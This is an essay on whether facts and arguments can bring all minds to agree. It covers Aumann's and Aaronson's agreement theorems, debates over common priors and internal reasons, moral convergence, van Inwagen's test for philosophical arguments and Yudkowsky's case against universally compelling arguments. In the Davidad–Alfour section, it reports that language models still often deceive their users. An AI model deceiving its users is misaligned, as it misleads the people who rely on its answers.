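Some doubt about what evidence means is reasonable. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors who look for nuclear residue in a country suspected of having a secret weapons programme. Residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue in every building would suggest that the instruments were faulty. Anyone who allows for faulty instruments can stop counting further residue as evidence of a programme, and two people can disagree about when to stop.

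### When people have different evidence

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann considered the opposite case, in which people share a prior but have seen different evidence. He proved that if their current opinions about a claim are common knowledge, those opinions must be equal, or, as it is usually put, they cannot agree to disagree. Common knowledge means that both people know both opinions, both know that they both know this, and so on without end.

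Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin and look only at their own. Both coins land heads, and Alice and Bob take turns stating the probability of two heads. Alice says "one half". She would have said "zero" if her coin had shown tails, so Bob now knows that it shows heads, and he says "one". Alice then moves to one as well. They now agree, though neither has shown the other a coin or given a reason.

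People can reach this kind of agreement without pooling what they know. If Alice and Bob want to know whether the coins match, each will put the probability at one half, whatever their own coin shows. They will go on agreeing on one half forever, even though combining their observations would give them the answer.

Real conversations don't go like this, and the time needed to reach agreement doesn't seem to explain why. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved that agreement can be reached quickly, although he had expected the opposite. If two people with a common prior take turns announcing their current estimates of a quantity between zero and one, they will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. For example, they need at most 64 messages to agree to within 1/4 with probability at least 3/4. The bound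 doesn't depend on how many relevant facts each person knows.

The proof tracks the average of each person's squared estimate over all the ways the world might be. While the two estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the larger of these averages by more than δε². Since no estimate exceeds one, neither average can exceed one, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

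Aaronson also described how people with limited computing power could imitate such a conversation. The number of steps again doesn't depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially as they demand closer agreement. He admitted that the procedure wasn't practical. His guarantee is relative to the shared prior, so two people who share a mistaken picture of the world will expect to agree quickly but may not do so.

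*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends bounds like Aaronson's to forecasts of several quantities at once and replaces full Bayesian reasoning with forms of calibration. Roughly, a forecaster is calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is easier to check than a prior, because checking it only requires comparing forecasts with outcomes. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) considers agents who announce which action they think best instead of stating probabilities. Their conversation can take arbitrarily many bits, even in problems that a better-designed exchange could solve with few.

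Aumann's assumptions are far from ordinary life. Aaronson imagines Bob saying that there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replying that she puts it at 90%. Under Aumann's assumptions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she can't expect it to differ from hers in any particular direction. Few people enter an argument expecting their opponent to adopt their view completely.

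### Where a common prior would come from

Aaronson concluded that the common prior was the unrealistic assumption, since neither the length of the conversation nor, in principle, the computation explains why people keep disagreeing. Thomas Kelly observes in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that sharing a prior means agreeing in advance about what any possible evidence would show. Aumann's theorem therefore applies only to people who would think alike if they had the same evidence. It doesn't apply to two historians who have read the same archives and weigh them differently, or to the logicians who have all read the same proofs.

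The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson defended common priors by asking where differences between people's priors come from. If Alice and Bob have different priors because they had different teachers, then they had the same prior before they met those teachers, and what the teachers taught them was just more evidence. Traced back far enough, the differences come from their genes. Alice then has to explain why she trusts an opinion she would not have held if she had been born with Bob's genes.

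Aaronson answers that a Sunday school teacher is partly giving five-year-olds a prior, and that the children are not updating one over all possible religions. He also argues that no plausible source could supply one prior for everyone. Shared human genes can't, because a prior has to cover experiences that a five-legged extraterrestrial might have, and then the extraterrestrial should presumably share it too. People could also choose different priors even if they based them on mathematics. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed making a series of experiences less probable the longer the shortest computer program that generates it, but program length depends on the programming language, and there are several ways to measure complexity.

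In Aaronson's view, having different priors is part of what makes Alice and Bob different people. Alice can work out what she would believe with Bob's prior without having any reason to adopt it. There may be several rational priors, but Aaronson rejects the idea that every prior is rational for whoever has it, because for almost any belief there is some prior that would justify it.

That leaves room to criticise Victor and Iris on the rational reading of "compel". To say that the draws rationally require them to expect more red balls, a critic needs a norm that goes beyond consistency, such as "never be certain of a contingent fact" for Victor, or "expect patterns to continue" for Iris. Many philosophers accept norms like these, but the theorems assume them rather than prove them. Kelly argues that the mere possibility of a dissenter shouldn't trouble anybody, because what matters is how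 good the dissenter's reasons would be. On his view, Iris's existence would not weaken Maya's case for expecting red, but that view doesn't give Maya a way to persuade her.

Building a common prior through conversation can take a very large number of messages. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) studies N agents, human or artificial, who start without one. For a single task, its worst-case bound is of the order of N²D + N⁷/(δε)² messages, where D is the number of possible states of the world that matter to the task. The first term is for building the common prior. The second is for reaching agreement once the agents have it, and like Aaronson's bound it doesn't depend on D. A task that depends on 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. The bound is an upper limit for one procedure, so another might need fewer messages, but it fits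 Aaronson's view that the difficulty lies in the priors.

### What argument adds

Argument plays a surprisingly small role in these theorems. An ideal Bayesian already gives every logical truth a probability of one, so she can't learn anything from a proof. Even in Aumann's setting, people change their opinions because they learn each other's, and they treat those opinions as evidence only because of their shared prior. Without a shared prior, Iris could accept Maya's report that 80 of 100 balls drawn from an urn were red, but reject her conclusion that they should expect red next, because Iris thinks white is overdue.

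Real people are not ideal Bayesians, and they do learn from arguments. A good argument can point out a consequence of their beliefs that they had missed, or suggest an explanation to which they had never given any probability. Victor might welcome the news that urns sometimes contain more red balls than he thought, but to take it seriously he has to give up his certainty, and Bayes' rule offers him no way to do so. Whatever leads him to reconsider has to act on some disposition that the model leaves out. Agreement among Bayesians therefore depends on shared evidence and sufficiently similar starting assumptions, and argument can't replace either.

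These results all concern beliefs about facts. In Savage's theory, a person's choices depend on her probabilities and her utilities, which measure how much she values each outcome. Bayes' rule changes only the probabilities. Maya and Tom could watch the urn until their forecasts were indistinguishable, and Maya could still hope for red and Tom for white. Philosophers have argued since 1979 over whether full information would also bring people's aims together, and no theorem about merging opinions answers that question.

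## Whether fully informed agents would share their aims, a debate since 1979

If people's deepest aims differ the way Maya's hope for red differs from Tom's for white, perfect knowledge would not make them want the same things. No argument about how to live could then compel them all by facts and logic alone.

### Reasons that start from a person's own motives

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her from her existing "motivational set" to a motive for doing it. This set includes her loyalties, projects and habits of feeling as well as her desires, and it need not be selfish.

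Such reasons can differ from the ones a person thinks she has. A man who wants a gin and tonic might mistake a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams held that he has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. Besides finding means to ends, deliberation can show someone how to fit two projects into one life, or lead her to imagine a plan so vividly that she stops wanting it.

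Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James, comes from a family of soldiers who insist that he has a reason to join the army. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. His family are claiming what Williams called an external reason, one that a person has whatever his motives. Williams objected that a reason must be something a person could act on. To act on this one, Owen would have to come to believe in it and so acquire a new motive. A stirring speech might give him that motive, but a defender of external reasons must show that he could acquire it by deliberating correctly. Williams argued that Owen can deliberate only from motives he already has, so any reason he reached that way would be internal. He concluded that the family can call Owen inconsiderate or selfish, but that calling him irrational is "bluff".

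Philosophers still dispute how this argument works. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* finds weaknesses in four versions of the standard reading and proposes another. Even if Williams was right, sound deliberation might lead fully informed people to the same aims, whatever motivations they started with. Constitutivists hope to show that it would, but Williams saw no sign of this. He also thought there was no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. If so, there may be no exact answer to whether an argument that changed someone's aims gave her a reason or merely caused the change.

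### Smith's argument from past agreement

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith agreed in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people's reasons depend on what they would want if they were fully rational, but he denied that these reasons vary from person to person. When two people argue about whether there is a reason to keep a promise, they think they are disagreeing about the same question, not each describing their own psychology. Smith concluded that people who talk about reasons presuppose that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. If they would not converge, on his view, there are no reasons of the kind people argue about.

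People can presuppose something false, as they did when they argued about who was a witch, so Smith needed evidence that rational agents would converge. He found it in history. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan 2019) sets out his argument that moral debate has helped to remove disagreements about slavery, democracy and the rights of workers and women, which once looked as entrenched as today's. Smith inferred that today's disputes would also end if everyone were fully rational, and that the trend is best explained by people discovering moral truths through reasoning. Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that liberal values have spread for millennia, on issues from torture to women's suffrage, because they are correct.

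Hassan accepts the trend for the sake of argument but doubts the explanation. A debate can change people's minds by what he calls arational means, such as a speaker's eloquence or good looks. People also hesitate to stand apart from a group. In an experiment that Muzafer Sherif published in 1936, people in a dark room saw a spot of light that seemed to move. Their reports of its movement differed widely at first but drew together when they gave them in front of each other. The light had not moved, so they were converging on an answer to a question with a false premise.

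Unequal power can produce the same effect. When one society occupies another's land, the occupied society may adopt the occupier's morality because it has lost the schools and other institutions that sustained its own. Hassan does not claim that arguments against slavery worked only by such means, but he argues that Smith needs a detailed history showing that people changed their minds for good reasons, not just a graph of rising agreement.

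Smith's induction has another gap. Everyone in those debates was human, and most already disliked pain and loved their children. Their eventual agreement is some evidence about what other humans would come to want, but Smith's conclusion is about every fully rational agent.

### Parfit's conditions for agreement

The British philosopher Derek Parfit defended a more guarded claim in *On What Matters* (2011). He held that people would have similar beliefs about reasons and morality if they all met four conditions:

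- They knew all the relevant facts, apart from facts about what anyone ought to do.
- They used the same normative concepts, such as the concept of a reason.
- They understood the relevant arguments and reflected on them carefully.
- No distorting influence affected them.

Parfit thought that people recognise some moral truths by intuition, much as they recognise that a simple inference is valid. He admitted that this view would be hard to believe if people's intuitions conflicted deeply even in ideal conditions, so the debate mattered greatly to him.

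The second condition excludes more people than it seems to. Parfit thought Williams lacked the concept of an external reason, so their long disagreement did not count against the claim. The fourth condition would make the claim empty unless one could identify distorting influences, such as self-interest or a religious upbringing, without first checking whether a person agreed with Parfit.

Parfit's claim is also about beliefs, while Smith's is about desires. A person who met all four conditions might agree with Parfit about what everyone has reason to do but, like the amoralist, not care.

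### The coherent Caligula

In 2009 the American philosopher Sharon Street collected a group of hypothetical agents she called ideally coherent eccentrics. One, borrowed from Allan Gibbard, is an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula who aims to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows every ordinary fact, draws every inference correctly, and has no other aim that conflicts with torturing people. Street argued that such an agent is possible and that he has reason to do what he wants. In her view, what anyone has reason to do depends on the values they start with, and most people's reasons overlap only because they share a human nature that could have been different.

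Kantians reply that no such agent could exist. Describing someone doesn't show that he is possible, just as we can speak of "the largest prime" even though Euclid proved there isn't one. Some imagined eccentrics do turn out to be inconsistent. Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, and who would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on a Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, considers a version of him who starts to care at midnight, when Tuesday arrives. His earlier and later selves are then in conflict, because on Monday he schemes to make himself suffer on Tuesday. A version who stays indifferent all through Tuesday is more consistent but harder to imagine, since minding pain seems to be part of being in agony.

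Caligula doesn't have this trouble, because his aim is the same every day. There is also a mathematical reason to think that consistency alone can't exclude him. The usual axioms of rational preference, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, require among other things that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If an agent who wants less suffering satisfies these axioms, reversing all her preferences produces an agent who wants more suffering and also satisfies them. For example, if the first agent prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, the second prefers C to B, B to A and C to A. The other axioms still hold after the reversal too.

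Caligula could understand perfectly well what pain is like. He chooses it over tickling because he knows how bad it is for his victims. So even if anyone who understood pain would see that it is bad, as a critic might say, this doesn't show that Caligula misunderstands it. To find a mistake in him, the critic has to show that what is bad for his victims gives *him* a reason to stop. Gewirth and Korsgaard tried to show this and apparently failed.

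Caligula could still be making some kind of mistake. Parfit would say that Caligula is wrong about what he has reason to do, even if he is perfectly consistent and right about everything else. The axioms don't settle whether he is. Caligula directly threatens Smith's theory, which requires every fully rational agent to share certain desires. He threatens Parfit's less, because Parfit's claim is about what people would believe, and Caligula might hold those beliefs too.

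### Free parameters

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that eventual agreement is unlikely even among ordinary humans, few of whom resemble Caligula. It examines whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and would want to act on it.

People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both vote for a hospital. If technology later lets them design lives from scratch, the first may favour a life of unbroken bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second might consider a poor one. Some present agreement also comes from pressure.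 The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a religious duty until the United States government moved to suppress it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

The essay's main argument covers two possibilities. The first is that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. People might not like these truths, and the correct view may seem alien to most of them. If believing a moral truth automatically motivates people, they may avoid learning truths that would demand a lot of them, as some people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If belief doesn't automatically motivate them, they may learn the truth and carry on as before. This is a good reason to doubt that actual people would act on the truth, but it isn't a problem for Smith, whose fully rational agents wouldn't avoid learning it.

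Now suppose there are no such truths, and that what is good for each person to pursue is whatever an idealised version of that person would want. Two people's idealised selves would agree if there were one correct way to idealise, but most people drawn to this view are suspicious of the idea that there is one. If each person reflects in the way she prefers, the result depends on what Moorhouse and MacAskill call free parameters, choices that neither facts nor consistency can settle.

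Even two classical utilitarians, who agree that only the total of happiness minus suffering matters, would have many of these choices left. They would need to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best (including kinds that nobody has yet had), and what sort of brain or machine produces them most efficiently. Other people would have to decide whether beauty or wild nature has value of its own, and how to weigh it against happiness. The method of reflection also leaves choices open. When an intuition conflicts with a simpler theory, some people give up the intuition and others give up the theory. Some would accept whatever conclusion an argument led to, while others would reject the conclusion that they should care no more for their own children than for strangers.

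The difficulty resembles the one about priors, since people might start with different ways of settling moral questions and have no neutral way to choose between them. How serious it is depends on how much agreement one needs. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even a small disagreement about which experiences are best could mean losing most of the value by somebody's standards. Condemning Caligula requires less agreement, since two people who disagree about which experiences are best can still both condemn him.

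Many people expect humans to agree with one another after reflection but not with aliens or machines. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this view has become less plausible than either extreme, that all of them would agree or that even humans would not, because human nature settles so few of these questions. For humans to agree in such detail, something outside human nature would have to lead them to the same view, such as much better arguments for the correct view than for its rivals, and that might lead aliens to it as well.

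### How far two walkers drift

*Convergence and Compromise* describes moral reflection as an at least partly random walk through a space of possible views. On this account, people's views are close together now because nobody has gone very far. Two people who set out from the same spot must still be near each other after ten metres, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles.

Suppose two people start at the same point and, in each round, each takes a step one unit long in a random direction. Each step adds one, on average, to the square of a walker's distance from the start. Because the two walk independently, the square of the distance between them grows by an average of two per round. They are typically √20, or about 4.5, units apart after 10 rounds, and √2,000, or about 45, units apart after 1,000.

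The result is very different if something pulls both walkers towards the same fixed point. The table shows what happens if each moves a small fraction of the way there before every step.

| Pull before each step | Typical distance after 10 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 45 |
| 1% of the way | 4.3 | 10 |
| 10% of the way | 3.0 | 3.2 |

With a pull of 10%, the average distance between the walkers never grows much beyond three units. A pull of 1% is almost impossible to notice after ten steps, but after a thousand it has cut the distance by more than three-quarters. So if people have only just begun to reflect, the closeness of their present views doesn't show whether a weak pull exists. Their remaining disagreements don't rule one out either.

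Two people's views would also stay close if they simply copied each other, as people did in Sherif's dark-room experiment. They could then settle on any view, and a second pair who started from the same views and copied each other would probably settle on a different one. Showing that reflection itself leads people to the same views would require finding people or societies that had reflected separately and still arrived at similar ones.

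### What might pull minds together

Human reflection doesn't look entirely random. People often reach moral views by arguments that would have persuaded their earlier selves, and many would trust the judgment of someone who had thought about a question for longer. Some defenders of convergence also draw an analogy with evolution. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes separately because light behaves the same way for both. Perhaps minds that live together also face common problems, and moral reflection leads them to common solutions.

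A society that cares above all about making paperclips and one that cares above all about making staples would probably both forbid theft, because it would hinder production. They would still have different final aims. The need to cooperate also gives the powerful little reason to care about anyone who can't help or harm them. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that chickens cannot organise or strike, and that humans slaughter some 200 million of them a day.

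Fully informed agents would be drawn more strongly towards shared aims if goodness were a concept that any sufficiently capable mind was bound to discover. AI researchers call such a concept a natural abstraction. Temperature is a plausible example, since it summarises the motion of countless particles in a way useful to almost any observer. In 2026 two AI researchers, David Dalrymple (known as Davidad) and Gabriel Alfour, debated in a published *Dialogue* whether good is a natural abstraction too.

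Davidad claims that language models came to grasp the natural concept of good sometime between OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). He thinks earlier models merely reflected human values. He once believed that a mind superhuman at everything else would also be superhuman at morality, but he changed his mind when programs such as AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess, showed that strategic skill could develop without any morality. He still thinks this is possible, but that in practice the most efficient way to gain strategic skill is to learn and correct nearly all human concepts, including moral ones.

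He admits that the models still often deceive their users. He compares them to a student who understands differentiation but makes mistakes in the exam. Such a student's mistakes follow a different pattern, and practice is much more likely to remove them. He thinks that no existing test measures the change well, but that people with over a thousand hours' experience of language models can judge a new one in about two hours.

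Alfour replies that no human or machine has yet found such a concept. People reason fairly well about situations close to ordinary life and badly about everything else. The models give contradictory moral answers depending on how someone words the question, and he thinks the answers people draw out of them reflect their own psychology. He also argues that a model can learn what humans think is good more easily than it can learn what is good. He is especially wary of judgments based on long conversations with the models, because anyone who spends a thousand hours with something comes to see the world partly through it. Davidad acknowledges that talking to models about the concept helped restore his confidence in it.

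To make the dispute easier to settle, Alfour and Davidad compared morality with calculating integrals, where mathematicians have an agreed definition and a set of methods that aliens would probably discover too. Alfour says that if morality were like that, whole classes of moral problems would have known solutions by now. Davidad answers that people could find the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral, and that rights to life and property may be early solutions of the same kind. When he says that minds committed to exploring will converge, Alfour objects that many great thinkers were committed to exploring and did not. Davidad replies that he doesn't mean within a human lifetime, though he predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have cleared up by 2032.

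Alfour has the stronger case, at least for now. Davidad's evidence comes mainly from impressions that other people can't easily check. Even a reliable test of the models' moral judgment would leave a problem, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing and then to behave well by human standards. If several models agree with thoughtful people about morality, that may show only that the models and the people learned from the same source. A system that arrived at human moral ideas without ever encountering them would be far better evidence. The two also differed over abortion, Fogelin's example of a deep disagreement. Davidad gave a foetus in its first few weeks almost no moral weight, and Alfour objected.

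### More than one place to stop

Reflection might also draw minds strongly towards several different points. The 2026 essay *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* defines a moral endpoint as a position from which no further progress is possible by that position's own standards. Facts rule out many candidates. For example, a society whose economic system doesn't work will tend to notice and change it. But two different positions could both survive every factual correction.

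The essay takes an example from ancient China, where the Confucian philosopher Mencius held that human nature is good and his successor Xunzi held that it is bad. Xunzi's view fits the Confucian belief that people need rites to improve them. If people were naturally good, rites would only lead them away from goodness, which is closer to what the essay loosely calls Taoism. In each combination, the view of human nature and the view of rites support each other, while mixed combinations are harder to maintain. Someone who prizes self-expression will probably settle on the Taoist combination, and someone who prizes perfection on the Confucian one. If a perfectly informed Taoist and a perfectly informed Confucian would each examine themselves and decide not to change, reflection has at least two endpoints.

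One reader answered that the combinations called incoherent didn't seem very incoherent. That objection is fair, since people could be good by nature and still benefit from good manners. Another reader doubted that there are endpoints at all, because people's motives will keep changing as long as evolution or deliberate redesign can change them, which would leave even less room for agreement. The essay's starkest pair avoids the first objection. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering may conclude that there should be no life anywhere, while someone who thinks that life's joys outweigh its sorrows will want a universe full of it. They could disagree in this way even if they agreed on exactly how much joy and suffering each future would contain.

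Some people who end up with different aims could settle their differences by trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in this than in agreement, and imagine people with ordinary values keeping the Milky Way while utilitarians take the other galaxies. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted without persuading the other. Such a trade would be harder to arrange with someone who wants every galaxy to be empty.

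## The case against universally compelling arguments since 1981

In 1981, Nozick mocked the hope that a strong enough argument could bring people together even if they would still want different things when fully informed. He joked about arguments that kill anyone who rejects the conclusion. Since then, several philosophers have concluded from philosophy's record that its arguments rarely compel everyone competent to judge them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that no argument on any subject could persuade every possible mind.

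### Van Inwagen's ideal audience

Ballantyne quotes David Lewis's 1983 warning that readers should not expect knockdown arguments for his theories, because nobody can defeat disagreeing philosophers "by sheer force of argument". Lewis allowed for a few possible exceptions, including a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Edmund Gettier. That paper persuaded nearly all philosophers that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. For example, someone who reads the time from a stopped clock may happen to be right without knowing what time it is.

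Peter van Inwagen agreed with Lewis. In *The Problem of Evil* (2006), he proposed that to succeed, a philosophical argument must convert neutral listeners while an opponent does his best to prevent it. *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2007) explains that the argument need not convert the opponent. Van Inwagen doubted that any argument for a substantive philosophical claim could convert a determined opponent, however rational.

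Hu's *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* describes a debate for testing arguments, held in a quiet room with a blackboard and plenty of chalk. The debaters and listeners are as intelligent and honest as possible and have unlimited time and patience. The listeners share the common beliefs of their time and culture, so an argument can pass the test even if its conclusion is false. For example, an argument that space is infinite might have passed in the eighteenth century but fail today.

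Van Inwagen thinks that almost no argument for a substantive philosophical claim would pass his test, because philosophers still disagree about nearly all of them. Fischer and Tognazzini think the test is too strict. Kelly and McGrath (2017), in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, object both to the test and to what van Inwagen infers from disagreement.

They object to the test by imagining a short, obviously valid argument from facts everybody knows to an important philosophical conclusion. No philosophical argument could be more successful than that. But perfect reasoners who knew the facts would already have drawn the conclusion, just as an ideal Bayesian has nothing to learn from a proof. The argument would therefore fail the test, because there would be no neutral listeners to convert.

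Hu replies that people can know two facts without considering them together. Everybody knows that all physical things consist of atoms and that some people hate each other, but few have concluded that some collections of atoms hate each other. Listeners with unlimited time could work through every such combination before the debate, so Hu suggests giving them that time only once the debate begins. This preserves the test, but makes the result depend partly on what the listeners happen not to have thought about yet.

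Kelly and McGrath's other, stronger objection is that disagreement among real philosophers is poor evidence about how perfect reasoners would respond, because real philosophers are busy and biased, and many have careers invested in their views. Van Inwagen's thesis also looks like a substantive philosophical claim itself, so if it is true, his argument for it probably fails his own test. The thesis could still be true, but he would have no successful argument for it.

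### Borrowing proofs from geology and history

Van Inwagen accepts that there are knockdown arguments outside philosophy. He thinks that anyone who understands the geological evidence and still denies that the continents move is "intellectually perverse". Ballantyne answers that facts like these have philosophical consequences. The jazz pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, so the world did not begin five minutes ago. The Earth rotates, so motion is real, contrary to what the ancient Greek philosopher Zeno argued. If historians have a knockdown argument that Peterson was born in 1925, philosophers have one that the world is more than five minutes old.

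John Keller replied in *On Knockdown Arguments* (2015) that an argument that is knockdown in its own field may beg the question when philosophers borrow it. If the evidence about Peterson is a birth certificate, for example, it can't reassure someone who seriously wonders whether the world began five minutes ago, because she will wonder the same about the certificate. Ballantyne had anticipated a similar worry and argued that even if philosophy has stricter standards than science, some philosophical claims can still meet the standards of science, and philosophers should be pleased about that.

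Taking the five-minute hypothesis seriously is probably irrational, as Ballantyne's definition of a knockdown argument requires, but saying so will not persuade anyone who already takes it seriously.

### How little philosophers converge

David Chalmers, who helped run the PhilPapers surveys, tried to measure disagreement among philosophers in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). The first survey, in 2009, went to about 2,000 philosophers in 99 leading departments, and about 47% of them replied. On 23 of its 30 questions, the most popular answer had less than 60% support. Physicalism about the mind had 57%, and moral realism 56%. Respondents were also divided over whether ethics is fundamentally about duties (26%), consequences (24%) or virtues (18%). Only the view that there is an external world and scepticism about it is mistaken had more than 80% support.

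One survey can't show whether opinions are converging, which Chalmers defines as a rise in agreement over time. He wanted surveys of philosophers and scientists from 1809 and 1909, but none exist, so he made a rougher comparison. In 1900 Hilbert published a list of 23 problems for mathematicians, who have clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven more. Philosophers haven't reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since Hilbert was setting tasks for researchers, while Russell was introducing beginners to questions philosophers had already failed to settle for centuries. But that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

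Chalmers's main explanation is that philosophers can usually deny a premise of their opponents' arguments without giving up much. A theist who is impressed by the argument that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would prevent suffering can conclude that God is not all-powerful and remain a theist. Philosophers learn from such exchanges, but they typically end up with more sophisticated versions of the same disagreement. In mathematics and experimental science, denying an axiom or a well-replicated observation requires giving up far more.

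Many philosophers prefer a different explanation, that once they find a reliable way to settle a question, the question moves to another subject, as happened with physics and psychology. Chalmers accepts that this has some force. But psychology left philosophy without settling how the mind is related to the body, and the explanation doesn't show why the remaining questions are so hard to settle. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) still finds no convergence on the big questions, even though professionals have long been producing more and more philosophy.

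This record strongly suggests that, on the causal reading of "compel", no existing argument about a big philosophical question compels everyone competent to judge it. Chalmers adds that the best philosophers seem to disagree about as much as the rest. The record is weaker evidence on the rational reading, because some philosopher may already have an excellent argument that her colleagues are wrong to reject. Chalmers thinks he would still know he was conscious even if any number of his peers denied that consciousness exists.

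### Counting minds

Philosophers are a tiny sample of possible minds. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky claims that no argument would persuade every physically possible mind, and he gives two separate arguments for this.

According to the counting argument, a trillion bits can specify two to the trillionth power minds, and a claim about all of them is false if even one is an exception.

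Suppose each mind independently has probability *p* of rejecting an argument. The probability that all *N* minds accept it is then (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Even if *p* is only one in 10¹⁰⁰, this is practically zero for an *N* this large. But if something all minds share guarantees assent, *p* is zero and they all accept the argument, however many there are. We can't tell from the size of *N* which case holds.

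One reader of Yudkowsky's post made a similar objection in 2013. Nearly all primes are odd, so a prime picked at random is very unlikely to be even. That is no reason to doubt that 2 is an even prime, because nobody picked 2 at random. Similarly, a Kantian has a reason for singling out the claim that the moral law binds every agent. She thinks that acting at all commits an agent to the law, which would explain why there are no exceptions.

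The same reader had first suspected that the counting argument refuted itself, because it generalised about all minds. In fact it generalises about *claims* about minds, and he withdrew the charge. His comparison with primes is still a good one. The counting argument establishes only that nobody should believe, without a specific reason, that an argument compels every mind. Kantians believe they have such a reason, and counting minds doesn't show that it is a bad one.

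### Building a mind that refuses

In his other argument, which doesn't depend on probabilities, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with a transistor that outputs +3 volts when the mind has just assented to some persuasive argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical system with a trapdoor under the transistor. At that moment, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, which indicates refusal. This is physically possible. For the argument to persuade the second system, something that nobody built would have to appear from nowhere and stop the man.

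More formally, let *M* be the set of all physically possible minds and let *A* be any argument.

1. Either no mind in *M* assents to *A*, or at least one does.
2. If none does, *A* doesn't persuade every mind.
3. If some mind *m* assents, there is a physically possible system *m*\* that is identical to *m* except that it withholds assent from *A*.
4. *m*\* is also in *M*.
5. So, in either case, some mind in *M* does not assent to *A*.

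Since *A* could be any argument, it follows that for every argument there is a possible mind that doesn't accept it. This reasoning is valid, and few people would dispute the physics. Step 4 is the weak point because it assumes that the altered system is still a mind, is still considering *A*, and is now withholding assent.

Whether the assumption is true depends on what the grey man does. If he only controls the system's speech, the system may believe the conclusion and merely report that it doesn't. He therefore has to prevent the belief from forming, and keep preventing it, because the system still accepts the premises and might draw the conclusion later. He also has to watch for the conclusion itself, since otherwise someone could get past him by rewording the argument.

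A system with such a grey man still seems to be a mind. A father may weigh evidence sensibly on every subject except whether his son is a thief, but nobody doubts that he thinks. A system that reasons well about everything except one theorem has a similar blind spot, though one that is harder to correct.

Another commenter in 2013 proposed a mind that runs a copy of an ordinary mind and believes the opposite of whatever the copy concludes. The copy rejects the sentence "7 is prime and 7 is not prime", so the outer mind accepts it, along with every other contradiction the copy rejects. Someone could reasonably deny that this system believes anything, but Yudkowsky doesn't need it. His conclusion allows a different mind to reject each argument, so no mind has to reject more than one. This makes his assumption easier to accept than if he needed a single mind that rejected every argument.

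Yudkowsky was writing against people who expected any sufficiently advanced AI to discover the true morality and obey it. In his view, they pictured a ghost in the machine, a reasonable inner self that could read the AI's program and overrule it if the program was wrong. But the AI thinks only by running its program, so there is no separate self to overrule it.

### Commitment instead of persuasion

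Kantians can reply that they never claimed everyone would be persuaded, as the reader who compared universally compelling arguments with the number 2 also pointed out. On a Kantian view, every agent is rationally committed to the moral law, including agents who deny it. A mind with a grey man inside would be committed to it too, and would be mistaken in denying it.

We can fairly call this mind irrational even though it can't help refusing. People often can't help their delusions either, and we still call those beliefs irrational, because judging a belief to be bad is different from blaming someone for holding it.

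The harder task is to explain what "rationally committed" means. One suggestion in the 2013 discussion was that a mind is committed to whatever it would believe after enough reflection, with accurate information and much greater intelligence. This makes the claim once again about what minds will in fact do. The construction argument then applies again, because an engineer could design a mind in which the grey man acts only after the reflection is over.

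A second suggestion was that an argument is universally compelling if no mind can reject it without contradicting itself. This standard is normative, and it might work for some proofs. But a hearer can often reject an argument consistently by giving up a premise. Iris doesn't contradict herself when she expects white balls because so many red ones have come up. By this standard, hardly any argument in science would compel every mind, and Kantians would still have to show that a consistently egoistic person contradicts themselves.

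People often limit the claim to rational minds instead. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a book on philosophical disagreement, for example, describes compelling arguments as those that would compel "any sufficiently rational agent". But "sufficiently rational" may just mean "persuaded by arguments like this one", which would make the claim trivially true. One of the 2013 commenters pointed out that the claim that ice cream is delicious could be defended in the same way. Whenever a mind disagreed, one could find a property it lacked and declare that nothing without that property was really a mind.

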